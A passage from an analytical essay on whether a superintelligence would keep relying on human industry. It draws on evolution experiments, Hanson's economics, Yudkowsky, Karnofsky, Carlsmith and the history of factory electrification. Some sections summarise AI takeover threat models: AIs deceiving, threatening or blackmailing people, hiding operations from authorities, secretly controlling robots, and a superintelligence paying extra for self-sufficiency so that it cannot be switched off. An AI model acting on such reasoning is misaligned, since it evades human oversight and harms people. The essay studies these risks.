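When the researchers rewarded all nine functions, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU. They then removed the rewards for one or two of the eight simpler functions, in every possible combination, and 124 of 360 populations still evolved it. When they rewarded only EQU, none of 50 populations evolved it, even though these populations produced more distinct programs on average (about 21 million, compared with 12 million when all nine functions were rewarded).

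In the population that Lenski and colleagues studied most closely, the first program to perform EQU needed 35 of its 60 instructions to do so, and 22 of those 35 also served simpler functions. Without rewards for the simpler functions, selection would not have favored keeping most of these instructions while the rest were still missing.

*The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (Arthur and Polak, 2004) found much the same with simulated electronic circuits. The program usually began with a single component, a NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when both its inputs are 1. At each step it randomly wired together two to twelve components and compared the result with a list of useful functions. If the new circuit came closer to one of these functions than any earlier circuit had, or did the same job with fewer components, the program kept it as a component for later steps.

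Within 64,000 steps, Arthur and Polak's program found a circuit that adds two eight-digit binary numbers, using a list of goals chosen to help with addition. The number of possible functions with as many inputs and outputs has more than 177,000 digits, so random wiring would almost certainly never have found this one. Arthur and Polak then removed one intermediate goal, the full adder, which adds two binary digits and a carried digit. In a million steps, the program could not find even a circuit that adds two-digit numbers.

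Only some simpler things work as stepping stones. When Arthur and Polak replaced the intermediate goals with arbitrary functions of the same size, the program did worse. Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to complain that they had "stacked the deck" by choosing a function that could be built from other useful functions. They replied that this is the situation evolutionary theory requires. That is a fair answer about evolution, but it means the experiments can't show how often complex technologies have useful simpler versions.

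### How far a designer can plan over the gaps

Mutation and random wiring are undirected, whereas an engineer can work for years on something that is useless until it is finished. The failures in these experiments might therefore be due to blind search, which a superintelligence would not rely on.

Both papers contain evidence for this reply. Lenski and colleagues wrote a 19-instruction program by hand that performs EQU, which 50 populations had failed to evolve without intermediate rewards. They also point out that 16 mutations could in principle have given the ancestor this ability, while the lineages that evolved it took between 51 and 721 steps. Arthur and Polak say that engineers have already solved the problem of designing efficient logic circuits, and that people now rarely invent things by combining components at random.

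The designer still uses simpler steps, but takes them in thought. Someone who writes an EQU program by hand works out partial results and keeps the ones that look promising, though none of them would be useful to a digital organism. *Chapter 8*, a set of course notes on Simon's essay, mentions that he compared the clues people follow in solving problems to stable intermediate forms. A designer can cross a gap that stops evolution because the designer can keep a half-finished plan that isn't useful yet.

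Lenski and colleagues also had the advantage of knowing exactly what each of the 26 instructions available for their program would do. Nobody knows a furnace or a chip plant that well, and how far a superintelligence could make up for the missing knowledge by calculation is a separate question.

Planning also doesn't improve a builder's starting tools. Someone with perfect drawings of an ASML machine but only a village forge would have to make better tools before they could build it. The middle claim therefore holds much better for building things than for designing them. Even so, a good planner could skip the stages that people went through only because they knew no better. Arthur and Polak trace radio broadcasting back to amplifiers made with vacuum tubes in 1912. A builder who already understood transistors might never need to make a vacuum tube.

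### Leaving the starting point behind

The experiments that support the middle claim also count against the strong one. Of the 23 mutations that first produced EQU, 20 destroyed at least one simpler function the parent program could perform. In the population that Lenski and colleagues studied most closely, one simple function disappeared a step before EQU appeared and another in the same step. The lineage had needed simpler functions to get that far, but it could then do without some of them.

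Arthur and Polak's circuits behaved similarly. The number of circuits in use sometimes fell because one better design could make several older ones obsolete. In one run, the program happened to invent a circuit for implication ("if A, then B") before one for negation, and it used implication in many later designs. It used implication less as more efficient components appeared.

No particular simpler function was essential, either. Each of the eight was missing from at least one of the 23 programs whose offspring first performed EQU. The evidence is that complex things need some simpler things that work, but not these particular ones.

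A defender of the strong claim could reply that something in each experiment never changed. The digital organisms always ran on the same 26 instructions, and all the adders that began from NAND gates were still made of NAND gates. But the researchers had fixed these things in advance and provided no way to alter them. A physical machine is limited to matter and the laws of physics in the same way, but that is only the weak claim. Chip plants and electricity grids are different, because people once lived without them and made them out of simpler things.

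Humans no longer need the stone tools they started with, but they still need food and air because their bodies can't run on anything else. That need has little to do with their intelligence. An AI needs electricity and processors, but it could in principle make both, and its software could move to any other hardware able to run it.

Existing knowledge is harder to do without. Even if a superintelligence learned a great deal without human examples, some of its knowledge would probably still come from human writing. But it could use that knowledge without further help from the people who wrote it down, just as an adult can read without help from the teacher who taught them.

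Proving the strong claim would require identifying a resource that a superintelligence has at the start, always needs, and can neither make nor replace. The most plausible candidates are skilled people and the worldwide division of labour. Whether a superintelligence could replace them depends on what they do and how hard it would be to do it another way, and we can't work out either from a definition of intelligence.

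## The economic case that it would stay dependent on the existing economy

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks the worldwide division of labour made people rich and that nobody will give it up soon. In *Dreams of Autarky*, he argues that futurists often go wrong by imagining some part of the future economy that needs very little from the rest.

Until a few centuries ago, he says, most people lived in small tribes that supplied nearly all their own needs. Since then, towns, regions and countries have specialised and now buy most of what they use from far away. The gains from specialising are much larger than the cost of shipping, partly because specialists who work near one another are better at improving what they do.

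Hanson suspects that human minds still expect to live in self-sufficient tribes. He points out that people readily restrict trade and that writers often set their utopias on islands or in isolated valleys. If he is right, a machine that makes everything for itself will seem more plausible to us than it should. That is a reason to distrust our intuitions about such machines, but it doesn't establish whether they would work. Living cells, which Hanson himself mentions, make most of what they need internally.

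His economic argument doesn't depend on the psychology. He grants that small isolated units are becoming more capable, but says that small units that trade are too, and that they "remain far more capable". Suppose a workshop that makes all its own parts and tools produces one machine a year, while a workshop of the same size that buys them produces a hundred. If a new technology makes both ten times as productive, the first will make ten machines and the second a thousand, so the first workshop's owner would still do a hundred times better by trading. Self-sufficiency would make economic sense only if technology helped isolated workshops much more than those that trade.

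A superintelligence could gain from trading with humans even if it were better at making everything. Suppose an hour of its robots' time could produce either 100 chips or 100 tonnes of steel, and a human firm could produce either 1 chip or 10 tonnes of steel in the same time. For each tonne of steel it makes, the superintelligence gives up one chip, while the firm gives up only a tenth of a chip. If steel trades at half a chip a tonne, both gain, because the firm has what economists call a comparative advantage in steel. This gives the superintelligence a reason to trade only while its robots' time is scarce and it can't just take the firm's land, ore and electricity.

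### Colonies, factories and runaway groups

Hanson applies his argument to several popular forecasts, including space colonies. European settlers in the Americas came from farming communities that were already largely self-sufficient, and their methods worked in the new climate, but they didn't go in large numbers until the journey cost about as much as moving within Europe. A space colony could exchange any amount of information with Earth but import only a tiny fraction of its materials. Hanson adds that self-sufficient colonies under the sea or in Antarctica would be easier, and hardly anyone wants to build those. Robots would avoid part of the difficulty because they need no air or food, but somebody would still have to launch their spare parts or find a way to make them in space.

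Hanson's second example is a "genie" factory, his name for a version of molecular manufacturing that Drexler came to favour, in which a factory the size of a refrigerator makes all standard consumer goods from designs and a few chemicals. He estimates that manufacturing takes up about 15% of GDP, and the physical equipment for it only about 5%. Placing atoms precisely would directly make the equipment cheap. To make the rest of manufacturing cheap too, a single device would have to handle quality control, waste and its own errors for any product, with no human help. Hanson says this would take AI far more advanced than any that existed when he wrote. That is a good objection to anyone who expects nanotechnology alone to make manufacturing cheap, but a weak one against a superintelligence, which would be the advanced AI he says is needed.

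In *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios*, Hanson later asked when general factories would displace specialised ones. General-purpose computers displaced most special-purpose signal processors, even though the specialised ones were faster and used less energy. Mass production made the general-purpose computers cheap, and reprogramming one was usually easier than designing a new device. General factories would likewise have to win on price and ease of reprogramming.

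He also considers a factory that can copy itself in much less than a year. Designing one seems very hard to him, but he says the first power to succeed could gain a "large and sudden" cost advantage. Its size would depend on how much production cost just before, and its suddenness on the copying time, the lead over rivals, and whether designs for useful products were ready. This is a big concession from the best-known critic of self-sufficiency, because it means he and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about how likely such a factory is, and much less about its consequences.

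The third example, a "local singularity", is a small group whose technology suddenly improves so fast that the group takes over the world. Hanson replies that advances in one place depend on advances everywhere else. For example, designing smaller chips keeps getting harder, but a richer world can afford to spend more on it. In the past, when regions had little contact, the smaller ones grew more slowly. A local singularity would require progress in some area to depend only on earlier progress in that area, and he writes that the world has not yet seen such a technology.

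Hanson argues that self-sufficiency is expensive, not that it is impossible, so his argument is strongest for people and firms that mainly want to be rich. A superintelligence that feared being switched off might accept the expense for safety. But it couldn't accept too great a loss while it still had rivals, because rivals that kept trading would outgrow it.

### Abilities that lie outside the head

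François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, makes a similar argument about intelligence. In his essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), he claims that most of a person's ability lies in tools, culture and surroundings. He says that children who grow up in the wild never acquire language or human behaviour, even if they later return to civilisation. A gifted person 10,000 years ago would have known only one language, with fewer than 5,000 words, and no writing. He adds that today's cleverest people don't have proportionally more power over their circumstances. Chollet concludes that civilisation as a whole will create superhuman AI, and that such an AI could not design its successor alone, any more than one person could.

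Other writers have since built this idea into their accounts of intelligence. *Extended Intelligence* (2022) argues that intelligence belongs to an agent together with parts of its context. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) compares testing an AI model without its usual tools, such as a code interpreter, to testing a literate person who is forbidden to write anything down. It attributes the growth of human abilities over the last 50,000 years to accumulated tools and institutions, with no improvement in the brain. Both accounts could also be true of a superintelligence that had made its own tools, and the larger system it belonged to wouldn't have to include any people.

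Yudkowsky answered Chollet point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He thinks much of Chollet's evidence reflects how human brains happen to work. Children have always grown up around other people, so evolution did not select for brains that could develop without them. Every newborn has to start learning from nothing, whereas an AI could copy what another AI had learned. All human brains are about the same size and speed, so the modest power of the cleverest people is weak evidence of what a mind that thinks thousands of times faster could do.

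His main example is the Go program AlphaGo Zero. People had built up knowledge of Go over many generations, and even a brilliant player who had to work it all out alone would lose to an ordinary professional. AlphaGo Zero used no human games, yet it became far better than any human after playing against itself for three days.

The philosopher Magnus Vinding, discussing the same family of programs, says that people often leave out the hardware. In *When Machines Improve Machines* and a longer critique published with it, he points out that engineers had spent decades developing the chips and years developing the algorithm before the famous few hours of practice began. Both men are right about Go, because the program could do without human knowledge of the game but not without human-made machines. Go is also an unusually favourable case, because its rules are simple and completely known.

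Chollet's points about learning, upbringing and communication therefore depend on human limits, but his point about equipment doesn't. Vinding makes that point in more detail.

Vinding says that people have always used their best existing tools, along with a huge number of older ones, to build their newest tools. He quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who describes Intel as a self-improving superintelligence made of people and computers. Intel's faster chips run better design software, which helps its engineers design even faster chips. Yet the company's growth slowed as it got bigger. Yudkowsky had pointed to Intel's dependence on the wider economy to explain why no firm had yet pulled far ahead of the rest, but Vinding sees no sign that this dependence will end.

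If a million times as many agents worked on better AI software, Vinding expects that shortages of hardware and energy would soon slow them down, and that fixing those shortages would require advancing the whole economy. If software design took 80% of the time needed to produce a better system, and making chips and power stations took the other 20%, even instant software design would make the whole process only five times as fast. The economist Chad Jones has a paper on how "weak links" of this kind could restrain AI-driven growth. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) describes much of his work as sensible but predicts much faster growth than his main scenarios do.

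Yudkowsky also accepts some slowing. He imagines AI researchers whose minds run a thousand times faster, who have computers but cannot do new physics or biology experiments. He suggests their progress might speed up by only fifty times. That would still fit ten years of research into about ten weeks, so even a severe bottleneck could leave room for very rapid change.

Vinding also says that most of our machines and energy technologies already reach 15 to 40% of the efficiency that physics allows. Starting from 15%, efficiency could rise by a factor of at most about 6.7, or fewer than three doublings. This limits what a builder can get from each unit of energy, but not how much energy the builder can collect. Vinding replies that building more power plants takes existing machines and energy. A new industry's first power plants would need these, but they would then supply energy for building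 the next ones.

None of these limits comes from the human brain, so a superintelligence would face them too. But they apply equally to an industry it owned and to one it traded with. They are reasons to expect it to expand more slowly than it can think, and to buy from others while its own industry is small.

### Rebuilding the ship at sea

Even a builder who controlled everything would have to keep it working while rebuilding it. The philosopher Karl Popper discusses this in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), in response to Plato, who compared the founders of an ideal state to painters who start by wiping the canvas clean. Popper answers that the painters, and the institutions that keep them alive, are part of the picture, so wiping the canvas would destroy them and their plans too.

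Popper also thinks nobody knows enough about society to redesign it all at once. If a reformer changes many things together and the result is bad, no one can tell which change caused it. He recommends small reforms, whose mistakes people can find and correct. In *The Poverty of Historicism* he adds that a planner can easily centralise power, but cannot centralise all the knowledge spread over many individual minds.

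A superintelligence might overcome part of this. It could gather and remember far more information than any planning office, though perhaps not tacit knowledge. It might also have an easier job than Popper's reformer, who has to make a society work for the people in it. A superintelligence that didn't care about people could build an industry without them, and then it wouldn't need to predict how they would respond.

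Popper's point about changing many things together applies to any mind. Suppose a superintelligence makes twenty changes to a factory and output falls. It can't tell from that one result which change was responsible. Trying every combination would take more than a million trials, but 21 well-chosen trials are enough if each change affects output independently of the others and the measurements are exact. A superintelligence might need even fewer if it could rule out some causes in advance, but it would still have to test the changes it was unsure about.

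The philosopher and economist Otto Neurath compared people revising their knowledge to sailors who must rebuild their ship on the open sea, without ever bringing it into dock. When they remove a beam, they must replace it at once, and they need the rest of the ship to support them while they work. Stronger or cleverer sailors would also drown if they took the hull apart, so this limitation isn't specific to humans.

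Neurath also said that the sailors could use old beams and driftwood to eventually give the ship an entirely new shape, so his analogy supports gradual replacement much better than permanent dependence. Popper's canvas analogy has the same limit as Descartes's house analogy, since the owner can pull down the house once there is somewhere else to live. Neurath himself was a leading advocate of planning whole economies.

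### A division of labour among copies

A superintelligence could leave the human economy without giving up specialisation, though Hanson assumes otherwise. It could run many copies of itself and give each one different work. One could specialise in ball bearings, another in industrial solvents, and thousands in the optics of chipmaking machines. Outsiders would see one self-sufficient system, but its division of labour could be as fine as the world's. Hanson's tribes were poor at least partly because they had so few people to divide the work among, a limit that a superintelligence with a billion copies wouldn't face.

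Copies would also have some advantages over human specialists. Training a human expert takes many years, and a firm that needs ten more has to find them or wait. An AI that had learned the work could run ten more copies of itself as soon as it had the computers. The copies would have no reason to keep trade secrets from one another or argue over contracts. In his reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky also argues that people combine their thinking badly because speech is slow. He mentions a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who had coordinated their moves in an online forum. One game is weak evidence, though, and markets are probably better than a forum at combining what people know. Copies could also share blind spots, unless the superintelligence deliberately made them different.

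This reply works better for knowledge than for equipment. A large chip plant is worth building partly because customers all over the world share its cost. If a plant costs $20 billion and makes 20 million wafers over its lifetime, the building and tools add $1,000 to the cost of each wafer. If a superintelligence built the same plant and needed only a million wafers, they would add $20,000 to each. It would have the same problem with the plants that supply its chemicals, lenses and pumps, and copying engineers wouldn't provide more customers to share the cost.

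A superintelligence might escape this dependence by wanting enough chips to keep a full-sized plant busy by itself, or by designing small general factories that cost much less to set up. Both become easier as its industry grows, so Hanson's argument gets weaker as the superintelligence expands.

### What Hanson has said since

Hanson has continued to doubt that one small project could overtake the world. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes a passage from Hanson's book that compares the idea to "a super-villain comic book plot". In this scenario, a single team with a tiny share of the world's resources becomes better than everyone else combined at innovation, theft or both, within days to months. Hanson lists fifteen reasons for doubt. One is that in 60 years of AI research, a system's overall design had made only a modest difference to its performance.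 Another is that humans seem to have overtaken other primates mainly by sharing culture, which may not have required much better brains. A commenter complained that Hanson's evidence was often weaker than his claims, and Muehlhauser, who calls Hanson one of the best-informed critics of the idea, agreed.

By 2023 Hanson was basing the argument on firms, which in his view are already superintelligences of a kind and improve only slowly (Hanson and Hanania, *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion*, 2023). But firms consist of people, who can't be copied or sped up, so they are a doubtful guide to a system that can be.

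In an essay from the same year, excerpted in *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), he argued that a sudden takeover requires three things that are each quite rare. The advance has to come in one big step, it has to improve many kinds of abilities, and one project has to keep it secret for a long time. If each had an independent 1 in 20 chance, all three would occur together in 1 of 8,000 cases. One reader objected that the first two aren't independent, because an AI that could improve itself would probably bring both at once. If those two always came together, the chance of all three would be 1 in 400.

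Hanson's forecasts about timing have held up less well than his economics. In *Dreams of Autarky* he expected software to become collectively much smarter than people long before anyone bothered to make a single program that could pass for human in conversation. In a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away. Companies have since built single models that converse fluently, write programs and answer questions in almost any field. This is evidence against his expectation that software would stay specialised. It is much weaker evidence that the companies could do without their suppliers, on whom they still depend.

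He has never claimed that growth must stay slow. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* he points out that factories can already double the amount of physical capital in weeks or months, but people can't produce new workers nearly as fast. In a common textbook model, a country that doubles its machines while keeping the same workers produces only about 26% more. If machines could replace almost all workers, output would instead rise in step with capital:

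*Y* = *AK*

Here *Y* is output per month, *K* is the capital stock, and *A* is how much each unit of capital produces in a month. If *s* is the share of output that goes into new machines and *d* is the share of machines that wear out each month, capital grows at the rate *sA* − *d*, and its doubling time is

ln 2 / (*sA* − *d*)

If machines produced goods worth as much as the machines themselves every month, and their owners invested 70% of that in more machines, the economy would double about once a month, ignoring wear. Hanson thinks doubling at roughly that rate is plausible. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later statement of his view, in which the economy doubles every few months or faster after a transition of about ten years. He expects that transition is likely to begin some time in the next few centuries.

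An economy that doubled every month would be about 4,000 times as large after a year. The machines that existed at the start would then be a tiny part of the capital stock, even if nobody had scrapped any. Such an economy would also need very little human work. So even if Hanson is right that everyone will go on trading, existing factories and workers could stop mattering to the economy. He argues that the economy will keep depending on trade and specialisation, which is a much weaker claim than that it will keep depending on today's industry.

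Both sides can therefore expect extremely fast growth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, for example, predicts that AI research will compress decades of technological development into years or months, and Hanson's monthly doublings are at least as dramatic. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about whether a small group could grow much faster than everyone else while buying little from them.

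If a group with a thousandth of the world's output doubled its production every month while the rest of the world kept doubling every fifteen years, the group would overtake the rest of the world in about ten months. If the rest of the world also doubled every month, the group would still have only a thousandth of the output after a year. Hanson predicts something close to the second case, because he expects the group to need other people's advances and to sell them its own. A group that pulled steadily ahead while buying a shrinking share of its inputs from outside would be evidence against him. Rapid growth with heavy buying from suppliers would be weaker evidence in his favour, because a superintelligence that planned to replace its suppliers would probably buy heavily from them first.

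## The view that it would use existing industry first and replace it later

People who hold this view largely agree that a superintelligence would begin by renting computers, buying parts and paying people. They say much less about when it would start replacing existing industry, which depends mainly on costs.

### Borrowing a civilisation

In *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, Yudkowsky and Soares address readers who think an AI could not be dangerous until it had built its own civilisation. They reply that an AI could quickly get the minds it needs by copying itself. They estimate that about 200,000 copies of GPT-5 were running at any one time in August 2025, although they put little weight on comparing copies with people. Factories are harder to copy, so they expect the AI to use human factories until it has something better.

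In 2008, Yudkowsky stressed that relying on suppliers limits how far a group's improvements can compound. In the supplement, he and Soares say the same dependence saves an AI work, because it can use human computers instead of inventing its own. Both points can be true, since the AI would save a lot of work by staying in the human economy at first and might gain a lot by leaving it later. But Yudkowsky gives no way to work out when the gain from leaving would outweigh the work saved by staying.

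He and Soares also point out that humans started out naked on the savannah and worked their way up to modern technology. They conclude that a superintelligence wouldn't find it especially hard to do something similar, particularly if it started with our factories. The human example is good evidence that building modern technology from almost nothing is possible, but weaker evidence that an AI could do it quickly or against opposition, because people took many thousands of years and nobody was trying to stop them.

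Holden Karnofsky describes a similar beginning without assuming superintelligence. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, he imagines many AIs, each about as capable as a person working remotely, trying together to overpower humanity. He assumes that training the first such system takes 10³⁰ calculations and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ per second. The computers that trained the system could then provide 10¹⁶ seconds of its work, enough to run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

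In Karnofsky's scenario, AIs would earn money and use it to rent more computers, which customers can usually do remotely. They would also recruit human allies by paying, deceiving or threatening them. The allies would rent property where the AIs could run servers and build factories. The authorities might not notice, because the property would officially belong to people. The AIs might also help human manufacturers produce robots that the AIs could secretly control.

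Karnofsky calls his calculation simplified, and the number of copies could be far too high or too low. But AIs no smarter than people would have even more reason than a superintelligence to use existing industry, since they would be less able to invent a substitute. Karnofsky mainly asks whether they could win, so he says little about what they would do with the old factories afterwards.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) lists the resources that an AI might use to gain power, partly to show the obstacles it could face. It could buy, rent or hack into computers, but making its own chips would require plants that cost billions of dollars. It could develop new technology, but some kinds of research require laboratories, workers and physical experiments, and people might notice any large operation. It could hire people, win them over or blackmail them, though their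 usefulness would depend on what work people still do in the economy by then.

Carlsmith thinks an AI could control automated factories, vehicles and power grids much more easily than ones that need human workers. He adds that much more of the world's infrastructure may be automated by the time such an AI exists. If so, human owners would already, for commercial reasons, have converted some industry to run without workers.

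In a footnote, he also says that most of the world's infrastructure is designed for people to use, which he counts as an advantage for humans in a conflict with AI. That design would also give an AI a reason to replace the infrastructure eventually, since providing for human workers adds to a factory's running costs.

### From car factories to robot factories

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who leads the AI Futures Project, gives the most detailed description of the change from old industry to new. In a 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he says that a company with superintelligent AI would probably buy car factories, or partner with their owners, and convert them to make robots. Manufacturers already produce millions of cars a year, and he thinks robots probably need similar parts and materials.

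At first, the company would use the human economy. It might pay millions of people, including some who knew nothing about construction, to work in special economic zones. A superintelligence would watch through each worker's phone and explain where every part should go. As robots became available, they would take over more of the work. These would include human-shaped robots, mining robots, construction robots and self-driving vehicles. The factories would also make machine tools and ore-processing equipment. The robots would build more factories, which would make more and better robots.

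Kokotajlo expects a superintelligence to learn to operate robots very quickly. He thinks producing enough of them would be harder, so he begins with car factories. His plan also shows that an owner can replace parts of a factory and keep the rest. A converted plant might keep its building, its power supply, most of its staff and many of its suppliers while making a different product.

His comparison between cars and robots is a rough guess. If robots needed many parts that carmakers don't buy, such as precise joints and sensitive hands, the company would have to expand the factories that make those parts too. That would slow the conversion, but also give the company more reason to use existing suppliers.

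### When to scrap a working machine

Suppose a superintelligence owns an old plant that works and has a design for a better one. The scrapping rule compares the cost of running the old plant with the full cost of the new one, including what it costs to build. The owner should replace the old plant if

*c*ₒ > *c*ₙ + (*r* + *d*)*B*

Here *c*ₒ and *c*ₙ are the old and new plants' running costs per unit, and *B* is the cost of building enough new capacity to produce one unit a year. The yearly return the owner could earn by investing elsewhere is *r*, and *d* is the share of the new plant that wears out each year. Together, *r* and *d* make up the yearly capital charge.

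The rule doesn't include the original price of the old plant, because the owner cannot get that money back by scrapping it. This gives old machines an advantage unrelated to how good they are.

An owner should sometimes keep an old plant even when a new one would be cheaper to run. Suppose the old plant costs 60 per unit to run and the new one would cost 20, but the new one costs 500 to build for each unit of yearly capacity. If the owner could earn 5% elsewhere and 10% of the new plant wears out each year, the capital charge is 15% of 500, or 75 per unit. The new plant's total cost is then 95 per unit, so the owner should keep the old one. If the building cost fell to 50, the capital charge would be 7.50 and the total 27.50, so the owner should replace the old plant.

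If a superintelligence's robots spend a month replacing a plant that works, they can't spend that month building an additional one. This tradeoff matters whether or not the superintelligence uses money. The faster its industry is growing, the more it loses by using robots for replacement.

In an economy that doubles every year, capital grows at a continuous rate of ln 2, or about 69% a year. The owner could earn at least that much by investing in growth, so with 10% added for wear, the charge is nearly 80%. The table shows how this changes the example.

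| Yearly capital charge | Cost of building the new plant | Total cost per unit, new plant | Running cost per unit, old plant | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 500 | 95 | 60 | Keep the old plant |
| 15% | 50 | 27.50 | 60 | Replace it |
| 80% | 500 | 420 | 60 | Keep the old plant |
| 80% | 50 | 60 | 60 | Tie |

Fast growth therefore favours reuse, contrary to what many people would expect, and makes existing plants more valuable to a buyer. At the 15% charge, a buyer who needed more capacity could pay up to about 233 per unit for the old plant before building a new one for 500 became the better deal. At 80%, the buyer could pay up to 450, even though the old plant costs three times as much to run. Under those conditions, Kokotajlo's company would be willing to pay almost as much for an old car factory as for a new one.

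Cheap construction favours replacement. At the 15% charge, replacing the old plant pays if the building cost is below about 267, but at 80% the cost has to be below 50. Fast growth would probably come with cheap construction, since an economy can hardly double every year unless its machines pay for themselves quickly. The old plants would then be replaced only if building costs fell far enough to offset the higher charge.

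Much of the disagreement between the three positions is about this building cost. If molecular manufacturing worked as Drexler proposed, a new plant might cost little more than its raw materials and energy, and few existing plants would be worth keeping. If a new plant required years of work by thousands of specialised suppliers, many old plants would be worth running even for a superintelligence with much better designs.

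### Waiting for a better machine

Rapid progress can also be a reason to wait. If the cost of building a new plant halves every year, anyone who builds one today could build the same plant for half as much a year later. The owner should therefore add the rate at which the cost is falling, again about 69% a year, to the capital charge.

In the economy that doubles every year, this raises the charge from 80% to about 149%. At a building cost of 50, the new plant's total cost rises to about 95 per unit, so the two plants no longer tie and keeping the old one is clearly cheaper. The owner should wait until the building cost has fallen to about 27, which would take roughly eleven months. A superintelligence that expected to keep inventing better factories might therefore skip several designs, even though each was better than what it had.

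### Sites, metal and electricity

The example so far leaves out that the old plant may take up a good site or use electricity the owner needs elsewhere. If another use of the site would be worth 50 for each unit the old plant produces, keeping the plant costs 110 per unit. If a new plant needs only a tenth as much land, its site costs 5 per unit. Its total cost is then 100 per unit, including the 15% charge on the building cost of 500, so the owner should replace the old plant.

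If land were plentiful, the owner could leave the old plant running and build new plants next to it. Replacing the old plant becomes urgent when the new industry has used up the free sites, the spare electricity or the most accessible ores.

The metal in old machines has a similar effect, except that fast growth makes it matter more. If an old plant contains metal worth 20 per unit of capacity, an owner who could earn 5% elsewhere loses 1 a year by leaving it there. An owner who could earn 69% loses about 14, which is more than enough to break the tie in the table's last row. However, the shortage favours replacement only if the new plant needs less metal for the same output, because otherwise scrapping the old one frees no metal for anything else.

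A superintelligence might also count the risk of relying on a plant that people could sabotage or switch off. If it valued that risk at 40 per unit, the old plant in the first example would cost 100, so it would build the new one at 95. It could therefore replace a cheap plant earlier, accepting the extra expense to be safer and more self-sufficient. But nobody knows how highly it would value that risk, and while it was still weak, openly building a replacement could be riskier than relying on the old plant.

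### How factories changed over to electricity

In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the economic historian Paul David (1990) tried to explain why productivity had grown so slowly during a wave of innovation in microelectronics and other fields. He compared the slow effect of computers on the economy with that of electric power, which had brought factories little gain until manufacturers changed their layout. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how American manufacturers made the change.

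In a steam-powered factory, one engine usually turned shafts that hung from the ceilings, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts turned all day even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

The first manufacturers to use electric power often replaced only the engine. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, the new motors stood in the basement near the steam engines they had replaced, and one motor drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts. Later, many factories gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft, which typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%. But fuel for power was only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of production, so even a 25% saving would have cut the total by less than 1%.

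Manufacturers gained much more when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order the work passed through them, and use overhead cranes where belts had been. In 1901, F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia, said electric drive often raised output by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. He was summarising reports from manufacturers who had chosen to electrify, so the average factory may have gained less. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works told Crocker he would have installed the motors even if they had used several times as much power as the old shafts.

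These figures support the argument that most of the benefit of a redesign can come from how the parts fit together. A factory saved a little fuel by replacing one part of the old system, but it could produce far more by rearranging the whole system. Crocker's manufacturers got their gains with the same machinery. A superintelligence could perhaps redesign much of today's industry by moving and reconnecting existing machines.

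The pattern of adoption also fits the scrapping rule fairly well. Some of the first factories designed around electric power were new ones, such as the plant the Keating Wheel Company built in 1897. It had six wings at right angles to the main building, a layout that would have been very awkward to power with belts and shafts. A company that has to build a factory anyway can choose the better design without giving up a working plant, but one with an old factory has to decide whether the better design is worth the cost of starting again. Some older plants went on using motors to turn their long shafts until the 1960s.

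Electric motors provided less than 5% of the power that drove machinery in American factories in 1899, 25% in 1909 and about 78% in 1929. Output per hour of work grew by 1.3% a year before 1919 and by 3.1% a year afterwards. Devine thinks better factory organisation contributed to the faster growth, though other things changed in those years too.

Building costs were only part of the reason for the delay. Before 1885, most direct-current motors had less than one horsepower, and in the early 1890s steam was still usually cheaper for factories that used a lot of power. Manufacturers were also slow to see what electricity could do. In 1891, the engineer H. C. Spaulding complained that they had not yet thought of using it to distribute power inside their plants. A superintelligence would probably notice a better layout much sooner, so the 45 years between the first electric motor in a factory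 and 1929 are a poor guide to how long it would take. It would still have to decide whether each old building was worth replacing.

*Computer and Dynamo* (David 1989), an earlier version of the 1990 paper, warns that the comparison between computers and dynamos has many limitations if taken literally. A superintelligence would differ from both, because it could design its own successors and direct their construction. The paper also calls the change from one technology to another path-dependent, meaning that the outcome depends partly on the steps taken along the way. If a superintelligence replaced our industry piece by piece, the new industry might therefore keep some features of the old one, such as voltages or port locations, long after the original machines had gone.

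Electrification also shows that a factory can replace its old machines and still depend on other firms. When a textile mill in Columbia, South Carolina, installed electric drive in the 1890s, it bought seventeen motors from General Electric. The scrapping rule can explain why a superintelligence would replace every machine that people had built, but not why it would stop buying from human firms. To become as independent as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, it would also need machines that could make one another at a reasonable cost, or a strong enough reason to do without suppliers even when buying from them was cheaper.

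## How much time existing industry would save

A superintelligence that refused to use existing machines would have to build up its own industry from a small start, which would take time even if it already had all the designs and knowledge it needed. The longer this would take, the more existing industry is worth to it.

Suppose the seed doubles in size every *T* years. After *n* doublings it is 2ⁿ times its original size. If existing industry is *R* times as large as the seed, the new industry catches up when 2ⁿ = *R*, so the delay is

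*t* = *T* × log₂ *R*

A seed one millionth the size of existing industry needs about 20 doublings to match it, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. That takes about 20 years if the seed doubles every year, 20 weeks if it doubles every week, and 20 days if it doubles every day.

In the dispute between the three positions, the size of the seed matters much less than the doubling time. In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, values the equipment, buildings and public infrastructure behind American industry at about $34 trillion. A millionth of that is $34 million, the price of a modest factory. The first phase of Terafab has a budget nearly 500 times as large, but starting with something that size would save only nine doublings. Those doublings would take nine days if industry doubled every day, or nine years if it doubled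 every year.

The formula probably overstates the saving, because no superintelligence would control all of existing industry on its first day. The formula also assumes that a small seed can double as fast as a large industry, which is doubtful.

### How fast machines could make more machines

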